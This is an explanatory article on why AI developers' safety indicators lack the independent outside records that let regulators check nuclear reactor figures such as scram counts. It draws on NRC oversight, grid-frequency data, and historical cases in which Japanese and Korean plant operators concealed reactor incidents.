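# Why AI safety indicators lack the independent physical traces that anchor reactor data

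## What makes a safety figure checkable from outside

Organisations that run hazardous technology periodically report safety indicators, which are figures or findings meant to show how safely they run it. Nuclear plants report how often a reactor shut down unexpectedly. Developers, the companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models, report how often a model refused a dangerous request or how it scored on a test of hacking skill. An indicator's worth depends heavily on whether anyone outside the organisation can check it.

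A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor's chain reaction, triggered automatically or by hand. When a large reactor scrams at full power, the grid loses about a thousand megawatts, and the grid operator sees the loss within seconds. By contrast, when an AI model fails a safety test, a program on the developer's own computers records the result in a file, and people outside the company learn of it only if the company chooses to tell them.

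The grid operator's measurement is an external anchor, meaning a record outside the reporter's sole control that can be used to check a reported indicator. Reactor oversight relies on such anchors only in part, since many of the numbers US plants report come from their own logs. An anchor can also be good for one purpose and useless for another. Four tests help judge whether it suits a given purpose, covering its origin, custody, relevance and completeness.

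### Four tests of an anchor

An auditor might check the $4 million in year-end cash shown in a firm's accounts against the firm's bank statement.

A record passes the test of origin if the event itself creates it. A payment from a firm's bank account changes the bank's ledger whether or not anyone at the firm reports it. A finance director's memo listing the year's payments fails the test, even if the director is honest, because it exists only if the director writes it.

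Custody concerns who holds the record after it is made. The bank keeps the ledger, and the firm cannot edit it. But if the firm downloads a statement and emails it to the auditor, the firm could have altered it first, so a careful auditor writes to the bank directly.

The record also has to bear on the quantity in question. The statement shows the cash balance almost exactly, but it provides almost no evidence for the firm's claim that its customers will pay the $10 million they owe, even though its origin and custody are equally good for both.

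Completeness is usually the hardest of the four to get. It requires that a missing event be detectable. Within a single account, a missing page is detectable because each statement opens with the previous one's closing balance, so the figures no longer add up. But an account the auditor has never heard of causes no such discrepancy.

Grid output does well on origin and custody, and a large unit cannot drop off the system without a visible loss of power. Its relevance is limited, though, because it can confirm that the unit stopped but not whether the emergency pumps started. The developer's file of test results bears directly on the reported failure rate, and the test program writes it automatically. But the developer holds the file, and an outsider who receives one cannot tell how many other runs there were.

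### How US reactor oversight uses indicators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its present system of indicators for civilian reactors since 2000. Agency staff write in the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that the previous system had a reputation for being inconsistent and highly subjective. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists sixteen public indicators, including unplanned scrams, unplanned power changes, leakage of reactor coolant, the condition of emergency power and cooling systems, and performance in emergency drills. The companies licensed to operate the reactors generate the data and submit them within 21 days of the end of each quarter. Submission is voluntary, but a regulation requires whatever they submit to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The scram indicator is the number of unplanned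 scrams per 7,000 hours in which the chain reaction was running, so a reactor with two unplanned scrams in 8,400 such hours scores 2 × 7,000 ÷ 8,400, or about 1.7. NRC staff review the figures and post them on the agency's website.

Thresholds then sort each indicator by colour. Green means performance is in the expected range. White means it is outside that range but still meets the safety objectives, Yellow means a minimal reduction in the safety margin, and Red means a significant one. Inspectors' findings receive the same four colours. The indicators and findings together place each plant in one of the five columns of the Action Matrix, a table described in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026). The column determines how much inspection follows. Every plant gets a baseline programme, while plants with worse results also get supplemental inspections and meetings with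 NRC management, and the agency can eventually order a shutdown. Of 95 reactors, 90 were in the top category for 2025 and five in the next, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. In January 2026, the Commission made the scheme somewhat more lenient by deciding that having several White results would no longer put a plant in the third column (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026).

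### Judges, records and tamper-proofing

Outside checking can involve three things that are easy to confuse. An independent judge is a person or body outside the reporting organisation that examines the evidence. An independent record is evidence the organisation does not control. A tamper-proof record is one that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. Any of them can exist without the other two.

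NRC inspectors are independent, but they work largely from the licensee's records. Under the NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July 2026, they compare reported indicators with samples of raw data from the plant's operating logs, maintenance records and corrective action files. Until then, they followed the NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2024). For scrams, they counted those in the licensee's event reports, checked that the indicator gave the same number, and verified the reported running hours. For coolant leakage, they compared the indicator with the licensee's daily measurements. Such comparisons catch errors in counting or classification, but would not catch an event that the licensee had left out of both the indicator and the records used to check it.

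Inspectors have more than paper records to go on. Each operating plant has two resident inspectors, NRC employees stationed there permanently. They walk through the control room, and the older procedure suggested that they might watch staff take a coolant sample or measure a leak rate. Their presence can make up for some of the weakness in the custody of the records, at least for the measurements they happen to see.

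It is hard to say how much the paper check adds. NRC staff reported in 2026 that the verification procedure had produced very few violations or findings since 2000, and that very few of those had moved a plant to a different column of the Action Matrix. Inspectors told them that the procedure took more time than its safety significance deserved. The agency has since retired it as a separate inspection, and the NRC's *Plant Status* (2026) now has resident inspectors check reactor-safety indicators after plant events that might affect them, such as an unplanned drop in power of more than 20 per cent. Inspectors would find few problems if licensees report accurately, but also if the check only compares two documents by the same author. For scrams, accurate reporting is much more likely to be the explanation, because a scram at power is so hard to hide. The small number of findings is weaker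 evidence of accurate reporting for a leak rate that exists mainly as an entry in the plant's log.

Whether outsiders can check these figures matters because the NRC has used them to decide how much to inspect. Its staff found that the average yearly count of indicators worse than Green was 86 per cent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014. They cited that fall, along with declines in scrams, accident precursors and serious inspection findings, as grounds for inspecting less. The Commission agreed in March 2026, and the resulting package reduces baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The staff reasonably described scram data as objective and generally not open to interpretation. An objective definition ensures that two honest people would count the same events, but it doesn't prevent someone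 from leaving an event out.

A grid operator's log is independent of the reactor licensee because the licensee does not control it. This holds even if nobody ever compares the log with a scram count. It would also hold if the grid company's own engineers could edit every line, though the log would then not be tamper-proof.

A record can also be tamper-proof without being open to outsiders or independent of the developer. A developer could write its test results to a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. Anyone who had kept a copy of the latest fingerprint could then detect a change to an earlier entry. But the developer would still keep the log on its own machines and might show it to no one. It would also choose which tests to run on the machines that feed the log, and the fingerprints would not expose an entry that was false when it was written.

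Proposals for outside scrutiny of AI tend to focus on who does the checking. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for independent auditors with deep access to companies' confidential information, arguing that outsiders are right to distrust firms "checking their own homework". But much of what such an auditor would read is still the company's own record. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty by grading audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. They put the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

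### The main AI indicators and who produces them

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, writes the shared guideline that defines each reactor indicator and how to calculate it, and the NRC accepts the guideline for reporting. A licensee that had a bad quarter cannot replace its scram rate with a more flattering statistic. If an indicator goes unreported, the inspector and regional managers are supposed to consider an extra inspection.

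AI developers have no common list of this kind. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an outline of one, covering safety test results, harms and near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and safeguards. Developers mostly publish four kinds of indicator, usually in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's evaluations and safeguards. An evaluation is a set of tasks or attacks run on a model to measure a capability, a tendency or the strength of a safeguard.

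Dangerous-capability results are scores on evaluations of skills such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. These scores depend on how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use and how hard the testers worked to draw out its best performance. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

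The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, and the jailbreak rate is the share of attempts to get round its safeguards that succeed. Both are fractions, so whoever picks the requests and attacks strongly influences the result. A model that stops 980 of 1,000 well-known attacks has a jailbreak rate of 2 per cent. The same model might let through 30 of 100 attacks that its developer has never seen, so a report could accurately give its jailbreak rate as either 2 or 30 per cent.

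Incident counts record harm or misuse after release. Outsiders hold part of the evidence, because most of the people harmed do not work for the developer. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 2,000 reports by 2024. Kolt and colleagues point out that it covers only tangible harms from deployed systems and leaves out near misses and vulnerabilities. That is a large gap by reactor standards, because the database lacks the early warning that scram counts provide. A scram ordinarily injures nobody, but the NRC counts scrams because they disturb the plant and can test its safety systems.

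The remaining indicator is the statement that a model has not crossed a risk threshold. Many developers have a written policy naming the capability levels that would call for stronger protections, and they announce which levels each new model has reached. The announcement resembles an NRC colour, but the developer sets the threshold, gathers the evidence and decides whether the model has crossed it. The announcement is also more a judgement than a measurement, because two careful readers of the same test results could disagree about it, whereas they could not disagree about a scram count.

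The table sets out the usual division of labour, with the scram rate for comparison.

| Indicator | Who designs it | Who runs the test or collects the data | Who selects what to report | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor scram rate | Industry body, with NRC acceptance | Licensee | Nobody: the list is fixed | NRC |
| Dangerous-capability results | Developer, sometimes with outside specialists or a public test set | Developer, sometimes an outside evaluator | Developer | Developer |
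| Refusal and jailbreak rates | Developer, or the makers of a public test set | Developer; outsiders can also test a released model | Developer, for its own figures | Developer; outsiders for their own tests |
| Incident counts | Developer, or the editors of a public database | Developer's monitoring staff, or members of the public who send in reports | Developer, or the editors | Developer, or the database |
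| Statement that a threshold has not been crossed | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |

Compulsory reporting would change less of this table than it might seem. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to give the federal government the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers deliberately attack a model. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and some biological models at a lower limit. The government would have received the results, but developers could still have run the tests themselves.

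Bringing in an outside evaluator changes who runs the test, and sometimes who designs it, but may change nothing else. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators typically get access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the work's timing, scope and publication. An evaluator can therefore reach its judgement independently but have no say over whether it is published.

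## The records a reactor event leaves, and who holds them

Unit 3 of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut scrammed from full power at 04:46 on 30 May 2023. Current had arced inside the breaker that connects its generator to the grid, the plant's protection system stopped the turbine, and the reactor shut down automatically. The licensee, a subsidiary of Dominion Energy, reported no safety consequences. It was an ordinary event of the kind the scram indicator counts, and several organisations hold some record of it.

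### The plant's own instruments

The fullest account is Dominion Energy's *Automatic Reactor Trip Due to Main Generator Output Breaker Ground Fault* (2023), which the company sent to the NRC 58 days after the scram. It traces the fault to leaks in the breaker's compressed-air system. The compressors ran longer to make up for the leaks, and moisture and oil collected in a fibreglass supply tube until current flashed over inside it. According to the report, all the control rods went in during the shutdown, and the auxiliary pumps that feed water to the steam generators started automatically. Pressure in the reactor coolant system fell to about 1,980 pounds per square inch, above the low-pressure setpoint of 1,892.

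An engineer judging how well the plant had coped would want these numbers, and all of them come from Dominion's instruments. On the morning of the scram, Dominion told the NRC that every system had responded as expected. The later report listed an exception, a radiation monitor on the condenser that had jumped to about six times its earlier reading and set off an alarm for a couple of minutes. A monitor there can warn of reactor coolant leaking through the steam generator tubes. Plant staff took samples the next day and found no sign of a leak. Nothing suggests that Dominion tried to conceal the spike, since the company reported it. But nobody off the site could have seen it, and the samples were Dominion's as well.

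### The notice and the resident inspector

Dominion notified the NRC's operations centre at 08:34, twelve minutes before the four-hour limit. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for May 30, 2023* (2023) reproduces the text the company emailed. The NRC has held a copy ever since, so custody of the notice does not depend on Dominion, but such a notice exists only if someone at the licensee writes it. An early notice is still useful as a check because it records the licensee's account before the investigation starts. Anyone can compare it with the later report, and doing so reveals the difference over the radiation monitor.

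The public may hear about a reactor event later than the NRC does. When Millstone's Unit 2 tripped at 03:41 on 11 June 2026, the licensee told the NRC in under two hours. The NRC's *Event Notification Report for June 15, 2026* (2026), dated four days later, lists the event.

The notice for Unit 3 also records that Dominion had informed the resident inspector. Resident inspectors are the only outsiders with routine access to readings that never leave the site. After a scram they can look at the control-room instruments, question the operators and follow the repairs, and NRC procedures provide for inspecting how staff and equipment performed. But two inspectors cannot watch a plant around the clock, and one who arrives after a scram before dawn has to reconstruct the event from plant computer data and the operators' memories. Some proposals would place evaluators inside AI companies in the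 same way.

### Lost output on the grid

*What Happens When a Nuclear Plant Suddenly Shuts Off?*, a post by the electricity-data company Grid Status, describes what an outsider could tell from public figures. Shortly before five in the morning, New England's nuclear output dropped by roughly 1,200 megawatts (MW), or nearly 14 per cent of demand at the time. Wholesale prices spiked, and about 290 MW of oil-fired generation came on to fill part of the gap.

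Identifying which reactor had stopped was harder. New England has three, and Millstone 2 had already been out for refuelling for almost two months, so it had to be either Millstone 3 or Seabrook in New Hampshire, which are similar in size. The region's grid operator meters its generators and would have known at once, but it does not make outages at individual plants easy to look up.

Grid Status then looked at prices, which New England calculates separately for more than a thousand points on the network. Each price includes one component for power lost in transmission and another for congested lines. The total prices at Millstone and Seabrook were almost identical, but the loss component was over $6 per megawatt-hour lower at Millstone, and congestion had built up in western Connecticut. Both differences pointed weakly to Millstone 3, although Grid Status conceded that the congestion might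 only reflect the large number of quick-start power stations in Connecticut.

The NRC had published its notice the day after the scram, and Grid Status already knew which plant was involved when it showed that the prices were consistent with that plant. Public grid data revealed the loss almost immediately and narrowed the source to two units, but did not identify the plant before the NRC's notice did. This hardly matters for checking a scram count, because a regulator would be asking about one named unit, and the grid operator's meter could show whether that unit had stopped.

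### Grid frequency

The same loss shows up far beyond New England. Generators across the eastern grid turn in step, at a speed that produces alternating current at 60 hertz (Hz). When one drops out, the rest briefly make up the missing power from the energy of their own rotation, so they slow and the frequency falls. Their governors then admit more steam or water, and within a minute the frequency settles slightly below where it started.

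How far it falls depends on the grid's frequency response. NERC's *M-4 Interconnection Frequency Response*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, expresses this as the megawatts of lost generation or demand for each 0.1 Hz of change. So:

change in frequency = lost power ÷ frequency response

For the eastern grid, NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives a median frequency response of 2,321 MW per 0.1 Hz over 44 events in 2024. A trip of about 1,250 MW should lower the frequency by 1,250 ÷ 2,321 × 0.1, or about 0.054 Hz, from 60 Hz to 59.946 Hz. With the mean response of 2,673 MW per 0.1 Hz, the drop is 0.047 Hz. The frequency reaches its lowest point in the first 20 seconds, before the governors have fully responded, and would be about 0.059 Hz below its starting value.

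A sensor plugged into an ordinary wall outlet can measure a change of that size. The University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) run FNET/GridEye, a network of more than 300 such sensors on 120-volt outlets across the country, according to ORNL's *Grid-wide performance monitoring*. *Recent Developments of FNET/GridEye* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2016) reports that the sensors are accurate to within 0.00006 Hz in steady conditions. The expected fall of 0.054 Hz is 900 times as large.

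Grid frequency varies constantly as supply and demand shift, which in practice limits what the network can detect. NERC's *2023 Frequency Response Annual Analysis* (2023) puts the standard deviation on the eastern grid at about 0.016 Hz. Losing some 380 MW of generation would change the frequency by the same amount. The network's software therefore also measures how fast frequency changes and raises an alert when it exceeds a set rate. A voting rule keeps a few faulty sensors from causing a false alarm. The software can easily detect the loss of a large reactor but might miss the loss of a small generator.

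Custody of this record is very strong, because a licensee that wanted to erase the dip would have to alter readings from sensors in hundreds of buildings it does not own. NERC uses the university's data for its own analysis. Liu and colleagues built a working sensor from a smartphone, a charger and a small circuit.

Frequency is a poor guide to how much power was lost. In the 2024 events, the eastern grid's response ranged from 1,227 to 6,457 MW per 0.1 Hz, so a fall of 0.054 Hz could mean a loss of about 660 to 3,500 MW. Engineers can narrow that range by allowing for the season and the starting frequency, but researchers with access to the sensor network still look elsewhere for the size of an event. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026) takes its frequencies from that network and its megawatts from NERC's records.

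The sensors can also give a rough location, because the disturbance reaches nearby outlets first. In a simulated generator trip, *A Simulation-based Education Approach for the Electromagnetic and Electromechanical Transient Waves* (2020) located the source to within 56 kilometres. Millstone and Seabrook are about 200 kilometres apart, so that accuracy would have been enough to distinguish them. *Success Stories* (Bilke, Liu and Wu, 2015) reproduces a real alert from September 2014 that estimated a loss of 640 MW and named a power plant in Kentucky as the nearest. Such an alert could have identified Millstone 3 on the morning of the scram. But ORNL lists the recipients as reliability organisations, power companies and federal regulators, and the 2014 alert carried a request to keep it confidential, so an alert could identify a plant without the public finding out.

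### What it would take to hide a scram

The scram indicator covers the previous four quarters. A reactor with four unplanned scrams in 8,000 critical hours (hours with the chain reaction running) scores 4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000, or 3.5. Under the industry's guideline, Green ends at 3.0, so this reactor is White and can expect a supplemental inspection. If the licensee left out one scram, the reactor would score 3 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000, or about 2.6, and stay Green.

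A licensee can therefore benefit from omitting a single shutdown. To hide it, the licensee would also have to withhold the notice to the NRC and the later event report, explain the loss of a thousand megawatts to the grid operator, and keep the resident inspectors from noticing that the reactor was off.

A licensee could not bring the score of a reactor with four scrams down to 3.0 by overstating its critical hours, because that would take 9,333 hours and a year has 8,760. With three scrams, overstating the hours can make a difference, since 6,800 hours give a score of 3.09 and 7,000 give exactly 3.0. But the licensee would then be claiming more than eight days of running that never took place, and the output meter would normally show no output for those days.

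Some scrams leave no trace on the grid. During start-up, a reactor is critical for a while before its generator connects, and a scram in that period counts towards the indicator without taking any power off the grid. Events in a reactor that is already shut down don't show up on the grid either, and some operators have hidden events that happened then. When a unit does stop supplying power, the lost output doesn't show whether the reactor scrammed or only the generator tripped.

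The NRC's verification procedure relied on the licensee's event reports and did not send inspectors to the grid operator. The grid record therefore protects the scram count mainly by deterring misreporting, because the licensee knows that other people saw the loss of output, whether or not anyone compares their data with its quarterly figures.

### Radiation beyond the fence

People outside the plant can also hold evidence of a radioactive release. On 28 April 1986, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant. Staff at first suspected a leak from their own reactors, but then they found contamination outdoors, and other Swedish stations were recording it too. The mixture of radioactive substances suggested a damaged reactor, and the winds had come from the Soviet Union. A reactor at Chernobyl, more than 1,000 kilometres away, had exploded two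 days earlier. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after Sweden had enquired in Moscow.

The outcome was less clear in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106 in the air with almost no other radioactive substances. A reactor accident would have released many substances together, so this suggested that the source was a plant handling spent fuel. Scientists used weather models to trace the cloud back to the southern Urals, home to Russia's Mayak reprocessing complex. Russia denied that Mayak was responsible, and no government has admitted to the release. Outside measurements established that a release took place and roughly where, but they could not force anyone to accept responsibility or explain the cause.

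Both releases were large. A faulty valve or a small leak inside a containment building would not register in another country, and often not even at the plant fence. A regulator needs measurements from inside the plant to get earlier warning.

*Remote monitoring of nuclear power plants in Baden-Wuerttemberg* (Wilbois, Ren and colleagues, 2013) describes how the German state's environment ministry, which supervised the plants, collected data directly from their instruments. At each site, isolating amplifiers passed on a copy of the original signal without letting the ministry's equipment disturb the plant's circuit. Separate processors then sent on the readings, which included neutron flux, core temperature, pressure, water level and radioactive emissions to air and water. The state also measured radiation and weather outside the plants, independently of the operators, and monitored sites just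 across the French and Swiss borders.

The system recorded about 5,000 data series, many at intervals of one or ten minutes, in a central database at a state institute. If a reading crossed a threshold, the system automatically alerted officials on call. Germany closed its last power reactors in April 2023, so the design is now mainly useful as a precedent.

Under this arrangement, the state received each reading as it was taken, so an operator could not go back a week later and alter an awkward one. Missing data would have left a visible gap in the regular series. A similar system might have sent the spike on Millstone's radiation monitor straight to the regulator's database, though a series with ten-minute intervals could have missed it.

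The sensors inside the plant were the weak point, because the operator installed and maintained them and the state only copied their signals. If one was badly calibrated or disconnected, both copies would be wrong in the same way. The off-site network provided a separate measurement, but only of what had escaped. Some of what a regulator wants to know, such as whether a crew would make the right decisions in an emergency, produces no continuous signal.

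### Which US indicators have an outside anchor

Independent physical evidence backs reports of scrams but not most of what US plants report, so the contrast people often draw with AI safety figures on this basis is only partly right. The NRC's verification procedure covered 17 indicators, including one for security. Only four concern events that could leave a trace off the site. For the other 13, the underlying record is normally a log, test result or attendance sheet that the licensee holds.

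| Indicator | Trace outside the licensee's control | What NRC inspectors compared it with | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | Lost output and a dip in frequency, if the generator was connected | Licensee's event reports | Strong |
| Unplanned power changes | Metered output, but not whether the change was planned | Licensee's documents | Fairly strong |
| Scrams with complications | The scram, but not the complication | Event reports and operating logs | Mixed |
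| Radioactive releases | Off-site radiation, if the release is large enough | Corrective action records, event reports and annual release reports | Mixed |
| Coolant leakage and radioactivity | None, though an inspector can watch the measurement | Operating logs and chemical analyses | Weak |
| Workers' radiation exposure | None | Licensee's exposure records | Weak |
| Availability and reliability of safety systems | None | Samples of logged hours and failure records | Weak |
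| Emergency drill performance and participation | Usually none | Licensee's scoring and attendance records | Weak |

The indicators for safety systems can depend heavily on the licensee's log. These systems, which include emergency generators and cooling pumps, are on standby most of the time. The licensee records how many hours each set of equipment was unavailable, how often it failed, and how many times it had to start. If a pump fails a routine test at night, the failure leaves no trace on the grid.

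The failure rate also needs a denominator, which the licensee may estimate. In simplified terms, two failures in 100 starts is a rate of 2 per cent, but an estimate of 200 starts would halve it. The procedure instructed inspectors to check that the estimates were reasonable, since overestimates could affect the equipment's apparent reliability. Inspectors did not have to verify every unavailable hour, and a plausible figure was enough where extra hours would barely change the indicator.

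Drill performance is the reactor indicator most like an AI developer's evaluation. It measures how often staff correctly classify an emergency, notify the authorities in time and recommend the right protective action. In many drills, the licensee writes the scenario, runs it and marks the result. Inspectors reviewed a sample of those marks, along with all real emergencies and formally evaluated exercises. They also checked that the first notification to outside authorities went out within 15 minutes. Still, an easy scenario or lenient marking would be hard to detect from the paperwork. Either could inflate the score, much as a weak set of attacks can make a model look harder to jailbreak than it is.

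The weaker indicators can still be accurate. Licensees have a legal duty to report accurately, and their staff know that an inspector may ask to see the original record or watch the next measurement. But these safeguards depend on people, and the agency has reduced inspection hours.

### The cuts of 2026

According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the 38 per cent cut in baseline inspection hours includes changes the commissioners approved in March 2026, changes made in 2025, and changes to security inspections that were then only proposed. NRC staff put the previous baseline at 2,012 hours a year for a typical two-unit site, so the cut implies a new baseline of about 1,250 hours.

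The NRC kept its two resident inspectors at each operating plant, which preserves the best check on records that can't be compared with outside evidence. The residents will take over some work from visiting regional teams, whose inspections will be smaller and less frequent. Inspectors will work remotely when reading documents and interviewing staff is enough. Remote inspection weakens that check, because a remote inspector sees mostly what the licensee sends.

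Inspectors can still use the retired procedure for verifying indicators. In a change notice dated 1 September 2026, the NRC (2026) made it an optional reference that they can follow within their time for general plant monitoring. The staff had argued for dropping the procedure partly because it produced few findings.

One explanation for that record is that the data were sound. If licensees had often miscounted scrams or copied leak rates wrongly, inspectors should have found many mismatches. The few violations they found mostly concerned how licensees had validated and reported the data. NRC staff also found that the yearly average number of scrams since 2020 was roughly half that of the first five years of the oversight system, despite a slight recent rise. Licensees could hardly have produced such a fall by leaving scrams out, because the grid also provides evidence of them.

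The other explanation is that the checks were shallow. The NRC allowed 19 to 23 hours a year for all the indicators at a one-unit site, or little more than an hour per indicator. It had halved its estimate in 2016, saying that the lower figure better matched the time inspectors spent. Even with more time, comparing documents would not have exposed a false entry in the log itself.

These explanations are compatible. The small number of findings over twenty-five years is good evidence that licensees copied and counted accurately, but very weak evidence that the logs were complete. Making the procedure optional therefore probably does little to weaken the NRC's protection against deliberate concealment. The greater risk is that licensees will keep records less carefully once they no longer expect a yearly check.

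The staff's own review shows that every indicator that was worse than Green in the ten years to 2024 involved a plant transient, meaning a disturbance such as a scram or a sudden change in power. These are the events that outsiders are best placed to see. The indicators based on drill scores, leak-rate logs and equipment records therefore stayed Green across the whole fleet for a decade. Good maintenance and forgiving thresholds could well explain this, but so could a tendency to record borderline results favourably, and nobody can tell which from the indicators alone. The NRC could learn more by comparing the results of leak-rate measurements and pump tests that an inspector watched with the results of those that nobody from outside attended.

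## Reactor events and data that were concealed

Operators in Japan and South Korea have falsified plant logs and other data that regulators relied on. Investigators later established what some of them had hidden, which records existed and how the concealment was discovered.

### Shika 1, June 1999

At 02:18 on 18 June 1999, an unplanned chain reaction began in Shika 1, a 540-megawatt reactor on Japan's west coast. The reactor was out of service for a periodic inspection, and the lids were off both the pressure vessel and the containment.

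Control rods stop a chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In a boiling-water reactor such as Shika 1, water pressure pushes them up into the core. Hokuriku Electric, the reactor's owner, explained the accident years later in a report to the government, *志賀原子力発電所 1号機の臨界に係る事故についての報告* (2007). Workers preparing for a test were closing the valves on the rods' water lines one after another, but they had started before shutting off the flow. Pressure built up and drove three of the 89 rods downwards. An alarm should have warned of the high pressure, but staff had disabled it for other work.

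The protection system sent a scram signal, but the three rods did not move because the valves that would have let water push them back in were closed and the tanks that supply emergency pressure were empty. The chain reaction lasted about 15 minutes, until workers had reopened the valves and the rods were back in.

Fourteen people, including the site head, then met in the plant's emergency room. Some of them said that the reactor might have gone critical. Many also knew that a report could disrupt the company's plan to start building a second reactor in about two months. The site head decided to tell nobody outside the company. In a video conference, plant staff told head office that the signal had been false.

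The accident left two automatic records, a paper chart from the neutron monitors and a printout of alarms. Someone wrote "inspection" on the chart, and the investigators could not establish who. Someone also cut the relevant part out of the alarm printout, and that part survived only in a copy that an employee had kept privately. The head of operations told the shift to leave the event out of the handover log. Although the chart and the printout met the test of origin, they did not meet the test of custody, because people with a reason to hide the event controlled both.

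Nothing outside the plant revealed the accident. Hokuriku later compared radiation measurements from before and after it and found no effect on the surroundings. Even the company could not determine the accident's exact severity, because the neutron monitors had gone off scale. World Nuclear News' *Shika 1 criticality rated at INES 2* (2007) gives Hokuriku's two reconstructions, in which power peaked at either 2 or 15 per cent of the reactor's capacity. In the more severe one, the chain reaction would have grown too fast for any control rod to stop, and only the heating of the fuel would have curbed it. Hokuriku said that neither scenario would have damaged the fuel.

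The concealment ended because of a scandal over mishandled data at hydroelectric plants, which led the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, Japan's regulator at the time, to order all power companies in November 2006 to look for past falsification. The log was blank, but *ＢＷＲ臨界事故と日本の原子力安全文化* (Kobayashi, 2007), a critical paper for a Kyoto University seminar, reports that one employee confessed when Hokuriku surveyed its technical staff. The company disclosed the accident on 15 March 2007, almost seven years and nine months after it happened.

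### Fukushima Daiichi 3, November 1978

A week later, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) disclosed a much longer accident at Fukushima Daiichi 3. This reactor was also undergoing an inspection when five of its 137 control rods slipped out, according to Japan Press Weekly's *7 1/2 hour-long N-plant criticality accident concealed for nearly 30 years* (2007).

At about 3 a.m. on 2 November 1978, an operator noticed an abnormally high neutron reading but did not suspect the rods. At about 8 a.m., a deputy leader on the next shift looked at the same instrument, checked the rods' positions and realised that the reactor was critical. Staff had the rods back in place by about 10:30 a.m. They then rewrote the plant's day book to hide what had happened, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Electric power companies report 97 of irregularity cases at N-plant operations* (2007).

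That concealment lasted 28 years. By then, Kobayashi writes, the only surviving record was a handwritten sheet that an employee of Toshiba, a TEPCO contractor, had kept. TEPCO simulated the event and concluded that the reactor had gone critical, but refused to publish the analysis. The government ordered Shika 1 to shut down after Hokuriku's disclosure but, according to Kobayashi, gave no such order for Fukushima Daiichi 3, partly because so little evidence had survived.

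TEPCO's *原子力発電設備の点検結果* (2007) reports that, in its wider investigation, the company checked about 6,500 instrument circuits, 3,800 computer outputs and more than 3,600 items in official records and reports. It found 112 slips, such as copying errors, but no falsification. The company also held group discussions with 1,874 technical staff and interviewed 60 people with long experience of inspections. Its questioning of staff uncovered 16 cases of falsification.

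The comparison is somewhat unfair because the record check mostly covered current equipment and recent documents, while all 16 cases began before August 2002. But TEPCO had also carried out a company-wide review in 2002, which missed them.

Reading the records more carefully would not have exposed some of the methods. Between 1994 and 1998, staff at three reactors of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant tested how tightly certain steam valves closed by measuring how fast the pressure fell. TEPCO concluded that they had probably shut a valve on the pipe leading to the gauge, which kept the pressure reading steady and made the leak rate look low. An inspector watching that gauge would have seen an accurate reading of the pressure in the closed-off pipe instead of the pressure the test was meant to measure.

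At Fukushima Daiichi 1, someone had programmed a plant computer to falsify sea-water temperatures. The computer went on producing altered values until December 2006, and later staff, who did not know about the programming, used them in good faith. The automatic record was therefore false from the moment the computer made it.

### Kori 1, February 2012

Kori 1, South Korea's oldest reactor, lost all electrical power for 12 minutes on 9 February 2012. It was in cold shutdown for maintenance, but fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor stops, and the pumps that cool it need electricity.

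World Nuclear News' *Safety culture questions after loss of power at Kori 1* describes how the back-ups failed. Two of the reactor's three grid connections and one of its diesel generators were under maintenance. A worker's mistake cut off the remaining grid supply, and a faulty air valve kept the standby generator from starting. Staff could have started another generator by hand, but reconnected the grid first. By then the water in the core had warmed from 36.9°C to 58.3°C. At that rate it would have reached 100°C in a little over 20 more minutes. The regulator found no fuel damage or release of radioactivity.

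The manager decided not to report the blackout and deleted the records of it. According to the regulator, the manager felt pressure to keep the reactor's record spotless because Kori 1 had recently become the first reactor in the country to receive a licence extension. The plant's rules required staff to restore the emergency generators at once, but they did not, and the next day they began moving fuel without a working generator. An international team reported these violations after visiting the plant that June (IAEA, 2012).

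The owner, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, kept the blackout secret for more than a month, Takano writes in an article for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a Japanese campaign group. By one account, it came out after a city councillor overheard people discussing it. Neither World Nuclear News nor the IAEA mentions the councillor, so the story is best treated as unconfirmed. The IAEA team found that the plant's internal oversight had failed to reveal the event.

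### Hamaoka's earthquake estimates

Chubu Electric's misconduct at the Hamaoka nuclear plant, about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, involved its calculation of the strongest earthquake shaking the site might experience. The plant lies in the area where seismologists expect a huge earthquake along the Nankai Trough, and all its reactors have been idle since 2011. To restart Units 3 and 4, the company had to satisfy the Nuclear Regulation Authority that it had estimated the shaking properly. A lower estimate could reduce spending on reinforcement and shorten construction, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

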